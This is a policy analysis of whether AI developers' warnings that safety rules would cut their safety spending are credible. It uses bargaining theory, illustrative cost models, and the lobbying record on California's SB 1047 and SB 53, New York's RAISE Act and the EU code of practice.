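# Whether AI developers' claims that safety rules would cut safety investment are credible

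## What the claim says and the four things it can mean

Frontier developers are the handful of companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, that build the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Each puts money, computing power and staff time into finding and reducing the dangers of its own systems, and accepts delay when it holds a product back for more testing. Together these make up its safety investment. A safety rule is a legal duty or liability meant to reduce harm from AI. When a government proposes one, developers and their trade groups sometimes object that it would reduce safety investment. This can be true even though the government usually wants the rule to increase safety work. A government that believes the claim when it is false gives up a useful rule, but if it dismisses the claim when it is true, it may end up with less safety work than it started with.

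### What developers spend, and why it may be too little

Nobody outside the companies knows how much they spend on safety. The closest public figure is a headcount, which a Bloomberg columnist commissioned in early 2026 after the companies declined to give numbers. Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. According to Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a reprint of the column, it found 373 people working full time on safety at the four companies named above, out of more than 11,000 employees, or a little over 3 per cent. The count was broad enough to include temporary fellows and people who hunt bugs for a bounty, but a search of public profiles also misses people. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the estimates too low but gave none of their own. Anthropic said that safety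 work is spread across its teams, so the count of 119 safety staff there leaves many out. Outsiders can hardly check a forecast that safety spending will fall when they do not know its current level.

Most of this effort is also voluntary. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025. In these documents, companies describe how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. Only a few jurisdictions have begun to turn such practices into legal requirements, so a developer could lawfully stop a good deal of this work.

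Some safety investment pays for itself. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gives the example of hallucination, in which chatbots present made-up facts as true. Unreliable systems are hard to sell for serious work, so a company that fixes the fault gains on its rivals and has reason to do so without a law. Companies have less commercial reason to prevent rare catastrophes, because they have little to show customers for preventing an accident that may never happen. A startup that must grow fast to keep its investors will probably worry more about falling behind than about a lawsuit some years off.

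Trout adds that safety research is costly up front and that competitors can use the results without having paid for them. Reputation works in a similar way. The Three Mile Island reactor accident of 1979 hurt the whole American nuclear industry, and a comparable AI accident would hurt every developer, so the careless firm would bear only part of the loss. Economists also point to firms that are judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the full damages they might cause and therefore too little afraid of causing them. Trout tested this with a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover, and concluded that the largest technology companies could pay and that many of the startups could not. To Trout's own surprise, the race for market share looked like the bigger problem. (The company accounts behind that test date from mid-2025.)

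The evidence that developers neglect catastrophic risk is weaker than the theory. Trout relies on press reports of rushed tests for dangerous capabilities, OpenAI's decision to disband its team working on controlling superhuman AI, and a survey in which 70 per cent of machine learning experts wanted safety research to have more priority. None of this measures a shortfall in safety spending. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion using theory alone, but it leaves out catastrophic risks and covers more ordinary errors, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice. In the model, one provider supplies an AI system to several competing businesses. The provider chooses how much safety training to do, the businesses bargain with it over the fee, and then they add their own safety training. Because the fee captures only part of what the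 provider's safety work is worth to its customers, the provider may do too little of it.

If a safety rule leads a developer to cut safety work, it will most likely cut research on rare catastrophes, whether it is short of money or trying to make a point. It might lose nothing for years by stopping that research, but it would soon lose sales if it stopped fixing hallucinations.

### Regulation before release and liability after harm

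Safety rules come in two broad forms, regulation and liability. Regulation imposes duties on developers before anyone is harmed, such as running certain tests or publishing a plan. The Frontier Act, a bill that two members of the US House of Representatives introduced in 2026, is a strong example. According to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*, the bill would let the government suspend the development or deployment of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Liability makes a firm pay for harm after it has happened, so it affects safety work only because firms anticipate having to pay.

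Shavell (1984) argues in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* that whether liability or regulation works better depends on four things: whether the authority or the firm knows more about the danger, whether the firm could pay for the harm, how likely the firm is to escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. AI developers know their systems better than any official does, which favours liability. But a catastrophe could cost more than some developers own, and Trout notes that victims would struggle to prove who caused a harm that arose from many AI agents interacting. Both of these problems favour regulation. In a formal model from the same year, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell shows that neither liability nor regulation alone reduces risk to the right level, and that using both is generally better.

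When developers make this claim against regulation, they will normally point to compliance cost, which is what a firm spends to meet a rule and prove that it has met it. Their case against liability rests on fear of the courts, and economics gives this argument some support. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that courts make mistakes, which makes lawsuits unpredictable, and that this risk discourages firms from entering a market or innovating in it. Their remedy, though, is a safety standard that the government sets in advance. A firm that meets the standard gets a safe harbour, which means it faces smaller penalties in court or none.

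### Forecast, mistake, bluff or threat

Suppose a developer tells a legislature, "This rule will make us spend less on safety." The statement may be a correct forecast, made by a firm that expects to cut safety spending and would do so even if it knew that it couldn't change the rule. It may also be a mistaken forecast, as when a firm sincerely overestimates the cost of compliance but spends at least as much on safety as before once the rule is in force. The firm may be bluffing, announcing a cut it doesn't intend to make. Or it may be making a threat it would carry out. In that case, the rule itself gives the firm no reason to cut, but it would cut anyway in the hope of making the government back down.

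The most important distinction here is between a threat and a warning. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980), Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining and nuclear deterrence, writes that a person who makes a threat says he will do something "he would manifestly prefer not to do" if the moment came. A person who gives a warning only points out what he would have good reason to do anyway. For example, telling a trespasser that you will call the police is a warning, while telling him that you will shoot is a threat. *Threats and Coercive Diplomacy* (2018), an article on the ethics of threats between states, repeats the philosopher Martin Gunderson's example of a dancer who tells his partner that he will step on her foot unless she keeps time. He is warning her if he says it will happen by accident, and threatening her if he says he will do it on purpose.

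Both kinds of forecast are warnings in this sense, even though one of them is wrong. A developer that says "the paperwork will take our best safety engineers" is warning the government about a consequence, while one that says "drop the bill or we stop our safety research" is making a threat. In practice a firm can present either as the other, and a threat seems more respectable when it sounds like a forecast. Asking whether the firm would still cut safety investment if it knew that the government would never give way helps to tell them apart.

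We can work out whether a firm would carry out a threat by reasoning backwards from the last move. A small game from Schelling fits this case if the government is the player who moves first. The government passes the rule or drops it, and then the firm keeps up its safety investment or cuts it. If the rule passes, the firm gets a payoff of 1 by keeping its investment up and 0 by cutting it, so it keeps investing. The government can work this out beforehand, and since it gets 2 when the rule passes and the firm keeps investing, it ignores the threat and passes the rule. But if the government believes that the firm really would cut, it drops the rule, because it expects to get 0 by passing it and 1 by dropping it.

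Words alone will rarely create that belief because, as Schelling puts it, talk can be cheap when moves are not. A firm might make its threat believable by taking an irreversible step that leaves it no choice. The threat might also be believable if the government can still repeal the rule after seeing what firms do. Suppose a cut in safety investment would set the firm back by 5, through lost staff and a higher chance of accidents, and repeal would be worth 50 to it. The firm then gains from the cut if it raises the chance of repeal by more than 10 percentage points. At 20 points the expected gain is 10 and the threat is credible, meaning that the firm would find it in its interest to carry it out when the time came. At 5 points the expected gain is only 2.5, so the firm would lose by carrying it out. The threat's credibility therefore depends heavily on regulatory commitment, the government's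 ability to keep a rule in place whatever firms do in response.

Schelling might call the 20-point case a warning, since the firm would have reason to cut when the time came. "Threat" still seems the better word, because the firm would cut only in the hope that the government would repeal the rules.

### Comparing no rule, a fixed rule and an open one

The following comparison is this report's own, and the numbers in it are made up. It uses three amounts:

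- N is what a firm would invest in safety with no rule.
- F is what it would invest under a rule that it knows to be fixed.
- R is what it invests under the same rule while it thinks the rule can still change.

N minus F is the genuine reduction, the part of the fall in safety investment that bargaining could not remove. F minus R is strategic withholding, the investment that the firm holds back to weaken, delay or block the rule. Their sum, N minus R, is the total fall that an outsider might see.

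| N | F | R | N − F | F − R | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 80 | 20 | 0 | Correct forecast: the reduction is genuine |
| 100 | 110 | 80 | −10 | 30 | Withholding that looks like harm from the rule |
| 100 | 110 | 100, with a cut announced | −10 | 10 | Bluff or mistaken forecast |

When F is 80, the rule reduces safety investment by 20 units, and the firm was right to say so. If the government wants to restore that investment, it must redesign the rule or pay for it.

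If F is 110 and the other two numbers stay the same, an outsider still sees investment fall from 100 to 80 after the rule arrives. But a rule that the firm had no hope of changing would have raised its investment by 10, so the firm is holding back 30. If the government retreats, it loses the extra 10 and teaches the firm that withholding works. Investment should rise to 110 if the government can convince the firm that the rule will stay.

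In the last row, the firm announced a cut but did not make one, and the rule, once fixed, would raise its investment. The firm was bluffing if it knew this and mistaken if it believed its own announcement, and the three numbers cannot show which. The difference hardly matters for the decision on this rule, since the rule does not cause the cut either way, but it does matter for how far to trust the firm next time. The gap of 10 between F and R may mean that the firm is withholding a little, or only that it is putting off new hires until it knows whether the rule will survive. Because ordinary waiting is not strategic withholding, one has to subtract its effect from F minus R before blaming the firm for the rest.

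Real cases can be mixtures. With N at 100, F at 90 and R at 70, a third of the fall is genuine and the rest is withholding, so the firm's claim is partly true. R can also be higher than both N and F. Trout cites research on the American nuclear industry for the view that a standing threat of tougher regulation helps sustain the industry's self-regulation. A developer might likewise spend more on safety while a rule is pending, to show that the rule is unnecessary.

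N has to be what the firm would have spent without the rule, which may differ from what it spent last year. The philosopher Robert Nozick observed that a person can threaten something while secretly hoping to have to do it. Similarly, a firm that already meant to shrink its safety team could blame the cut on the rule. If it would have cut spending to 80 anyway, N is 80 and the rule caused none of the cut. A firm can spend only one of the three amounts at any one time, so the other two are always estimates.

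Theory does not settle whether F should lie above or below N. In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety standard never lowers investment among firms that stay in the market. A standard below what they would choose anyway has no effect, and a stricter one raises their investment to the required level, unless it is so strict that the provider leaves or its customers stop using the system. But Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement and has the regulator pay for audits, so the model omits much of the compliance cost that developers would complain about. Tsoy also cites an earlier model by Laufer and colleagues (2025), with one provider and one business customer, in which weak safety regulation lowers safety investment. Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier model's cost assumptions and its lack of competition among customers.

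### When spending falls and safety does not

Even a genuine reduction may do no harm. Safety methods get cheaper, and a firm can then buy more safety for less money. Tsoy's model shows how. The amount of safety training that a business wants its system to have is

$$k_m = \left(\frac{\beta b A}{\lambda}\right)^{1/(1+\beta)}$$

where λ is the price of one unit of training, b is how much the business stands to lose from accidents that more training would prevent, A is how strongly its profits respond to its costs, and β is how quickly accidents fall as training accumulates. Take β = 1, so that doubling the training halves the preventable losses. The formula then reduces to the square root of bA/λ. If the price λ falls to a quarter of what it was, the business wants twice as much training, and its bill for the whole amount, λ times k_m, drops by half. An accountant would record a 50 per cent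 cut in safety spending at a firm whose system had become safer.

Pooling can have a similar effect. Trout suggests that if the law required developers to insure against catastrophes, much of the safety research might move to a single insurer that they jointly owned. Each developer's research budget could then shrink without any loss of knowledge, because the companies would no longer be paying separately for the same discoveries.

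A firm's safety investment can also fall because it withdraws a product, since a chatbot that is no longer on sale needs no safety team. If a strict rule leads a developer to drop a product with a safety budget of 20, its total safety investment falls from 100 to 80, as in the first row of the table, and the product can no longer hurt anyone. Some customers may do without, and others may switch to a supplier that takes less care. If enough of them switch, the systems people use end up less safe than they would have been with no rule.

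## What developers have said safety rules would do to safety work

The best public record of what AI companies say about a safety rule comes from the debate over SB 1047, a California bill that Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September. The bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test these models for the ability to help cause mass casualties or highly damaging cyberattacks, adopt a written safety and security protocol, and keep the ability to shut the models down. After a catastrophe, a court would have considered the quality of the protocol in deciding whether the developer was liable.

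OpenAI (2024), Anthropic (2024) and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) all wrote to legislators about SB 1047, and none of them said that it would spend less on safety if the bill passed. The passages of Google's and Meta's letters that journalists quoted contain no such statement either. In the debate over the bill, the claim that a safety rule would reduce safety investment was mostly implied, and trade groups came closer to making it than developers did.

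### Who came closest to saying it

SIIA and CTA's *Request for Veto of SB 1047* (2024) comes closest to claiming outright that safety rules would reduce safety work. In this letter to Newsom, two trade groups, the Software & Information Industry Association and the Consumer Technology Association, wrote that the bill would probably make AI less safe by restricting "the development of AI tools designed for safety as well as red teaming". Red teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults, is core safety work. But the groups didn't explain how the bill would restrict it or name any company that would do less of it. They also argued that there are no agreed standards for measuring the risks of frontier models, which is a reason to expect trouble with compliance but doesn't show that anyone would do less red teaming.

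The AI Alliance, whose members include IBM and Meta, said briefly in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* that the bill would "thwart advancements in safety and security". Most of its argument concerned open-source software.

In OpenAI's letter to Wiener, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models, and that states competing with it for scarce experts would spread government expertise too thinly. He did not mention the company's safety budget. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision of the bill, which was fair as far as the safety duties go. Kwon objected to state officials overseeing the safety protocols, but he never said that the protocols would cost too much or get in the way of OpenAI's own work. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, has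 compiled a table of each developer's lobbying up to mid-2025. It lists OpenAI as arguing that outside evaluations and incident reporting would hinder innovation, but Kwon made neither argument in this letter.

Google and Meta were blunter about the bill. According to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024), Google said the bill would make California one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI. The European Audiovisual Observatory, a Council of Europe body that follows media law, quotes Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, as writing that the bill "will make the AI ecosystem less safe". Sherman's statement was about the whole ecosystem, so it could be true even if Meta did not change its safety spending.

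A company might avoid making the claim explicitly even if it believed it. Saying "we will cut our safety team if you pass this" would tell customers, staff and the next legislature that the company considers its safety team optional. A trade group can make the same prediction without committing any of its members. Companies may also be franker in private meetings, which leave no public record.

Some opponents of the bill had little reason to worry about losing this kind of safety work, because they didn't believe in the danger. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) called the harms the bill addressed "entirely theoretical". Chamber of Progress (2024), another technology trade group, wrote of "nightmare scenarios for which there is no basis in reality". Someone who holds this view will think that money spent on preventing catastrophes is wasted, so it would be odd for them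 to object that the bill would reduce such spending.

### The five kinds of claim

The statements about safety fall into five groups, and only the first two concern a developer's own safety investment. The third quotation comes from CalChamber (2024), a letter that the California Chamber of Commerce wrote for eight business groups, including the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA).

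| Claim | Example of the wording | Who wrote it | Whose safety work would suffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and money go to paperwork | A short reporting deadline would "distract people trying to respond to a potential incident" | Anthropic | The developer's own |
| Liability discourages testing and frank disclosure | Lawyers would add risks to the list, "diluting their informational value" | Andreessen Horowitz | The developer's own |
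| Protective technology comes more slowly | Businesses could not develop "the very AI technologies that could protect them" | CalChamber | Makers of defensive products |
| Fewer open models and less outside research | Liability risks would end up "foreclosing open-sourcing large models" | CalChamber, in a later leaflet | Researchers outside the company |
| Companies leave or withhold products | Companies may "simply not release models in California" | Rep. Zoe Lofgren, quoted by OpenAI | Possibly nobody's |

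Opponents often complained about compliance costs, but much of what they counted as a cost was safety work. Andreessen Horowitz listed SB 1047's expensive duties as cybersecurity protections, detailed testing procedures, annual reviews of the safety protocol and an outside auditor. Chamber of Progress quoted its own lawyer on its campaign page, *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, about the "substantial upfront investment in compliance and monitoring infrastructure" the bill would require. A developer that paid for testing and monitoring for the first time would spend more on safety. Its total safety spending could fall only if it cut other safety work to pay for the new duties, and none of these opponents said that a developer would do this.

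Andreessen Horowitz came close to making this claim about startups. It pointed out that even well-funded ones spend most of their money on computing power and have little left for lawyers. If their legal costs rise, they have to spend less on something else, though not necessarily on safety. Supporters of the bill answered that the $100 million threshold would exempt most startups. Andreessen Horowitz replied that many AI startups now pass that figure, and that the bill would also cover companies that only modified a large model.

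The most specific claim about diverted staff came from Anthropic, which wanted the bill amended rather than dropped. The draft gave developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Anthropic said, based on its experience running its models, that such a short deadline was more likely to distract the people handling the incident than to help, and it asked for 15 days. This is a modest claim, since it concerns only a few people for a few days.

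Anthropic also had a broader worry that if a state agency wrote detailed rules at this stage, it might be wrong about what prevents catastrophes, and companies would be stuck with poor practices. Anthropic had spent months writing its own safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and still found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product launch. If the agency's rules were wrong, safety investment might hold steady, or even rise, while producing less safety.

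An early version of SB 1047 required developers to certify their risk assessments under penalty of perjury. Andreessen Horowitz predicted that lawyers would advise startups to list every conceivable risk, and that readers would then be unable to pick out the serious ones. It cited a study of corporate financial reports in which analysts made worse decisions once the volume of disclosure passed a certain point. The comparison is reasonable and supports the claim that disclosures would become longer and less useful, but it offers little evidence on whether companies would test less.

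Some of the objections did concern testing. CalChamber noted in March 2024 that a developer would have to establish that a model was safe before training it, but couldn't test a model it hadn't trained. Anthropic found a similar problem in the July version of the bill, which could be read as barring outsiders from testing a model until someone had already tested it. A legislature can fix both drafting problems without giving up the rule. Meta's Sherman wrote that there were "no existing benchmarks" for the safety testing the bill called for, according to Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. If so, a developer would have to invent the tests, which again means more safety research.

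No company or trade group explicitly argued in these letters that a developer might stop looking for dangers because a plaintiff could later use its test results against it in court. This would be the most direct way for liability to reduce safety work. SIIA and CTA may have been hinting at it when they mentioned red teaming.

CalChamber argued that dangerous models will come from places California cannot regulate and that Californians will need good AI to defend themselves, so a rule that slows American developers would leave people more exposed. It repeated this argument in almost the same words in its *Floor Alert*, a leaflet urging legislators to vote no. The bill could in principle have had this effect, but building defensive products is different from making one's own model safe. A developer could double its spending on model safety while defensive products fell behind. Testing CalChamber's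 claim would therefore require measuring how fast defensive tools improve, and a company's safety budget would be very little evidence of that.

Andreessen Horowitz similarly argued that hackers could exploit the "kill switch", the shutdown mechanism that the bill required, much as they can exploit a back door in encryption software. If this is right, a required safety measure would itself make the model more dangerous. This argument also doesn't depend on how much the developer spends.

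**Open release.** Some developers publish the weights of their models, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can download and modify them. The AI Alliance argued that this helps safety because outsiders can find weaknesses, and their discoveries improve closed models too. The bill's shutdown duty was hard to reconcile with open release, since a developer can't switch off a copy on someone else's computer. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, warned Newsom in its *Statement on SB 1047* (2024) of "serious harm" to open source for startups and academic researchers.

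The objection that the bill would discourage open releases has perhaps the clearest mechanism of all the objections about safety. If a company stops releasing its models for fear of lawsuits, outside researchers lose the material they work on, and their work doesn't appear in any developer's budget. The Markup noted that Meta had gone further than its competitors in releasing models, so Meta's warning was partly a prediction of its own conduct, which made it somewhat more credible. But by the AI Alliance's own account, nobody had yet openly released a model above the bill's computing threshold, so the loss would come only with future models. Wiener also denied that the bill banned open source.

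OpenAI wrote that the bill would lead "world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state", but did not say that OpenAI itself would leave. In the warning about withheld models, Kwon was quoting Lofgren, a member of Congress. Chamber of Progress said that liability for what others did with a model would bring the development of large models "to a halt".

Fortune (2024) reported that Wiener called the relocation warning a "tired argument" because the bill would cover anyone who offered services to Californians, wherever they were based. Andreessen Horowitz disagreed, saying that developers could escape the law by leaving the state. Wiener also recalled that technology companies had predicted an exodus when California passed its privacy law in 2018, and that it did not happen. Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that Apple and Meta had recently held back AI products from the European Union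 because of its regulations.

Even if companies left, their safety investment would not necessarily fall. A developer that moves from San Francisco to Texas can take its safety team along, and one that keeps a model out of California still has to make it safe for everyone else. SIIA and CTA argued more convincingly that users would turn to "less safe foreign models", the case from the previous section in which customers switch to a less careful supplier.

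### Developers and employees who expected the opposite

Anthropic's two letters on SB 1047 contain the most direct statements about safety investment from any developer, and they suggest that rules would increase it. In July 2024 Anthropic told the chair of an Assembly committee that the private sector lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks and that "regulatory incentives to invest in safety and security are needed". At the time it still opposed the bill as written. It proposed that companies write their own protocols, that the state punish them for lying about these, and that a company with a poor protocol share liability if a catastrophe followed.

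After the legislature adopted many of Anthropic's amendments, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It listed among those benefits that the bill would push AI companies to invest in the science of reducing risk, and not only in making their systems more capable. It also said that some companies had not adopted safety protocols, that others were vague about theirs, and that nothing prevented a company from misleading the public about its tests.

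By July, Anthropic had applied its own safety policy to two major product launches, and it called the policy a reasonable burden for any company that could afford to train a model covered by the bill. This counts against the idea that such safety duties would use up a large developer's budget. But Anthropic gave no figures, and following a policy it wrote itself costs a company less than proving to a state official that it has followed it. Anthropic also presents itself as investing heavily in safety, so it stood to gain from a law that made its rivals do the same.

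A rule that binds every developer can be expected to protect safety budgets because it removes the competitive disadvantage of spending more on safety than rivals do. Wiener also told legislators, according to The Markup, that nobody knows who will run the companies in five years or "what kind of profit pressures those companies will face". A legal duty would stay in force after an executive leaves, when a voluntary safety budget they approved might be cut.

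Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, supported the bill for similar reasons. He told reporters that when "a lot of money and power and reputation is on the line", a company can't be trusted to follow its own procedures. As an example, he said that in 2022 Microsoft gave a few thousand users in India an early version of an OpenAI model without approval. He believed that SB 1047 would have prevented this or led an employee to report it promptly, but that is guesswork, and he was already a public critic of OpenAI. Still, he had seen from inside how a voluntary procedure could fail, while most of the people who wrote the trade groups' letters had not.

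Improve the News' *Employees at Meta, OpenAI, Google Sign Letter in Support of California AI* reported that staff at three companies that opposed the bill had signed a letter in favour of it. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also said that California should probably pass it.

### From opposing state bills to asking for federal rules

Companies had objected to safety rules well before SB 1047. According to the Future of Life Institute, in 2022 and 2023 Google lobbied European institutions not to classify general-purpose models as high-risk under the EU AI Act, and Meta sought exemptions for open-source systems. Both said strict duties would hinder innovation. OpenAI argued that a model such as GPT-4 should not face strict duties unless someone adapted it for a particular use.

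Most of them later accepted much of what the EU asked for. In 2025 the EU finalised a voluntary code of practice that developers of general-purpose models can follow to show they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it, and Meta refused. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. If developers had thought the safety duties in particular would damage their safety work, one would expect them to have avoided that chapter.

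The arguments in the United States changed little in 2025. New York's legislature took up the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which trade groups including CCIA and Tech:NYC opposed. According to the Institute, they said the bill was too broad, could conflict with federal policy and would hamper innovation. In California, Senator Scott Wiener introduced a lighter bill, SB 53. His office said it would turn the companies' voluntary commitments into law "to establish a level playing field", which is again the argument from competition. Anthropic endorsed the bill and urged California to pass it. After the legislature passed it, Meta called it a step in the right direction.

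The biggest dispute that year was over pre-emption, a federal law that overrides state laws. Google, Meta and OpenAI wanted it, and Anthropic opposed it because it feared weaker oversight. The three companies said that state rules would conflict and slow the industry down. Developers have made this form of the paperwork argument most consistently in their own names. It is fairly plausible, because proving the same thing to several states in several formats adds no safety. But the objection is to the number of rules, and a single national rule would address it.

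By July 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had each published proposals for overseeing frontier models, which Axios compared in its *Behind the Curtain* column. All three wanted outside experts to test these models before release, and a body that could limit access to models it judged too dangerous, but they disagreed about what kind of body it should be. Amodei wanted a federal agency, like the one that oversees aviation, with the power to block a release from its first day. Hassabis preferred a standards body that the industry would fund and the government would oversee, with reviews that would be voluntary at first and might become compulsory later. Altman proposed an international forum led by the United States and modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. In September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules.

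Anthropic's position changed the most. In 2024 it asked California to drop a proposed new regulator and leave the content of safety protocols to the companies. Two years later its chief executive wanted an agency that could stop a product launch. But Anthropic had also told Governor Newsom in 2024 that more prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two or three years, and had cited aerospace as an industry where they work, so the change was less abrupt than it looks. OpenAI had said in 2024 that it supported federal regulation, so its later position added detail. Google's shift is harder to reconcile with its earlier position, since it had argued for years against binding duties on general-purpose models.

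None of this proves that the companies now think rules are good for safety budgets. Axios pointed out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and technical staff to get through a certification process. Critics fear that the rules will mainly keep smaller competitors out. Andreessen Horowitz made a similar point in 2024, contrasting the "armies of lawyers" at large software companies with startups that would have to hire outside counsel. If they are right that large companies can more easily afford compliance, paperwork is least likely to crowd out safety work at the largest developers, whose models SB 1047 was written to cover.

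## How compliance duties move safety spending within and between firms

Compliance costs always make a company poorer, but they reduce a profit-maximizing company's safety work only under certain conditions. The effect depends mostly on whether the costs grow with each extra piece of safety work. Developers who complain about paperwork tend to assume that money spent on compliance must come out of something else, perhaps safety work, which is often wrong for such a company.

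### Fixed costs and costs per test

Suppose a developer gains something from safety work, because customers trust it more and it has fewer accidents to pay for. Let s be its spending on safety, G(s) the gain, and K a fixed compliance cost, such as the yearly cost of writing and publishing a safety plan. The developer's profit from safety work is

$$\Pi(s) = G(s) - s - K$$

The developer should increase spending until the last unit spent brings in just one unit of gain, which is where G′(s) = 1. K does not appear in this condition because the developer pays K whatever s it chooses.

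As a made-up example, suppose a developer that spends s on safety gains G(s) = 2√(60s). The gain from one more unit of spending is √(60/s), which equals 1 when s is 60, so the developer spends 60, gains 120 and keeps 60. A rule with a fixed cost of 5 leaves it with 55. If it cuts safety spending to 55 to recover the 5, its gain drops to 114.9 and it keeps only 54.9, so the cut makes it slightly worse off.

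A cost that attaches to each unit of safety work is more harmful. Suppose the developer must document every test and pay someone to check the documents, which adds 10 per cent to the cost of testing. The developer now stops where √(60/s) = 1.1, at about 49.6 instead of 60, which is 17 per cent less safety work. By the same arithmetic, a rule that raised the gain from safety work by 10 per cent, for instance by fining careless firms, would raise the best level from 60 to 72.6.

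Most duties in the new American state laws look like fixed costs, because a company must meet them however many tests it runs. California's SB 53, the lighter bill that followed SB 1047, requires the largest developers to produce safety frameworks, report incidents, maintain internal governance systems and protect whistleblowers, according to Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law*. New York's RAISE Act also requires a transparency report with each new frontier model or substantially modified version, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). That cost rises with the number of releases, so a developer could reduce it by releasing fewer versions but not by testing each version less.

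Independent audits are closer to a cost per test, since auditors will probably charge more when they have more testing to check. Illinois's SB 315 will require such audits from January 2028, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. But the fee would have to rise steeply with the amount of testing to give a developer much reason to test less.

### When a fixed cost does reduce safety work

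Companies don't set budgets by calculating the exact optimum. Management may give the safety department 60 for the year and tell it to pay for compliance out of that. If compliance costs 5 (K = 5), the department has 55 left for everything else. This cut in other safety spending is real, but it is also a mistake, because in the example another 5 for the department would bring in 5.1. Senior managers might never notice a loss of 0.1, however, so this kind of crowding out is quite plausible.

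Evidence from inside companies suggests that compliance money doesn't all come out of a fixed safety budget. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of five years of research on how companies handle responsible AI (which covers fairness and privacy as well as safety), found several studies in which regulation helped staff get money for their work. It reports that employees often cite legal risk to persuade their managers, including the risk from laws that have not yet taken effect. This argument works best in companies that already have strong legal and compliance departments. The research doesn't measure how much safety spending rose, and much of it concerns ordinary products.

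Compliance can take scarce specialists away from safety work even at a company with plenty of money. If only ten employees can test whether a model helps with biological weapons, and a rule takes up one of them for a year, the company loses a tenth of that testing until it can train or hire someone. A new rule also makes every developer look for the same specialists at once. This effect should fade as more people enter the field. It also depends on who does the compliance work, since lawyers can write most of an incident policy but can't run the tests.

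Compliance costs can reduce safety spending at a firm that can't raise more capital. A startup with 20 to spend on everything has 15 left after paying a compliance cost K of 5. If it always gives a tenth to safety, its safety spending falls from 2 to 1.5. Andreessen Horowitz had this kind of company in mind when it warned about startups' legal bills. The laws that followed mostly don't apply to such companies. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows that both SB 53 and the RAISE Act define a "large" developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million, and that neither law targets small developers. A smaller firm still has some duties in New York if it trains a model with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP), the usual measure of training computation. But a firm that can buy that much computing power can also afford the cost of reporting.

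Rules that reward a firm for meeting a stated standard can turn that minimum into a maximum. The strongest such reward is a safe harbour, which protects the firm in court. Suppose a developer spends 60 on safety, 35 for its customers' sake and 25 only because it fears lawsuits. If the law protects any developer that spends 40, this one has no reason to spend more, so its safety spending falls by 20. If the law sets the standard at 70 instead, the developer will spend another 10 as long as the protection is worth more than 10 to it, and otherwise it can stay at 60. These rules therefore risk reducing safety spending when the standard is below what careful developers already do.

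The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (GPAI) offers a much weaker reward. Muller and Teilhard De Chardin, in *GPAI Code of Practice*, expect that signing it may bring fewer audits, less friction with regulators and easier information requests. These benefits would not stop an injured person from suing, so a developer that fears lawsuits still has a reason to exceed the minimum. The code's safety and security chapter matters only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *GPAI Code of Practice*.

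Penalties may also lead firms to do only the minimum. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) argues that high compliance costs give companies a reason to get around as much of the EU AI Act as they can, while fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of global revenue give them a reason to comply with its literal wording. A company under both pressures might do only what the text requires. Whether this lowers its safety investment again depends on how much it was doing before.

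### What compliance is likely to cost

The published estimates come from both sides of the debate, and all are rough. In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) asked several leading chatbots to read the RAISE Act and estimate how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply. Rinehart is a critic of the bill who works at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank. The chatbots' estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year, or roughly one full-time employee, and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year.

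Asking chatbots to estimate what a law will cost is an odd method, and Rinehart took the wide range of answers as a sign of how uncertain the cost was. AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US* had already called compliance estimates "notoriously unreliable" before trying the same method on other rules. The New York figures also date from June 2025, when the bill still required regular outside audits. The governor signed the final amendments in March 2026, and the law takes effect in January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's summary.

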